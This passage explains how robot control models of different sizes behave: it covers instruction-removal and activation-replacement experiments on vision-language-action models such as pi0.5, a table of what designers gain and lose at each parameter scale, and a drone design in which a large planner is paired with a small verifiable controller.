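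In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested five of these models in more than 420,000 runs. When they removed the instruction, the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters fell only from 99% to 96% on one set of tasks, but from 99% to 12% on another. The model therefore relied mainly on the picture wherever the scene made the goal obvious.

Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the robot attempted another. The robot repeated the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 runs, even though the scene was different. They conclude that the activity encodes fixed positions in the workspace rather than a general idea of the task. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they replaced activity in late layers at every step. The model may have nearly finished computing the movement by those layers, leaving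 little opportunity to adapt it to the new scene.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses similar replacements to study how π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7, respond to changes in wording. Like other tests, these experiments cannot rule out failures in untested situations.

### What a designer gains and gives up

The boundaries between these scales are rough.

| Parameters | Examples | Gains | Losses |
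|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 40 | Swimmer, oscillators, cart-pole equations | A person can follow every calculation | Narrow range of behaviour, and often much design by hand |
| 100 to 10,000 | Linear controllers, quadrotor network | Cheap to run, and small enough to attempt a proof | Too many weights to read, and little ability to use images |
| 1 to 42 million | Humanoid motion controllers | One controller for thousands of movements | Proofs about the whole loop with current tools |
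| 450 million or more | Vision-language-action models | Written instructions, camera images and unfamiliar homes | Any complete account of behaviour, and fast, cheap computation |

A designer can also combine a large model with a small controller. In *VLN on the Fly* (2026), a vision-language system plans a drone's path, and the 2,084-parameter quadrotor network turns that path into motor commands. An engineer could try to prove that the small network keeps the drone close to the path, but the proof would not show that the path was safe. Since the path consists of positions, ordinary software could check each one against a map of known obstacles before the drone flies there.
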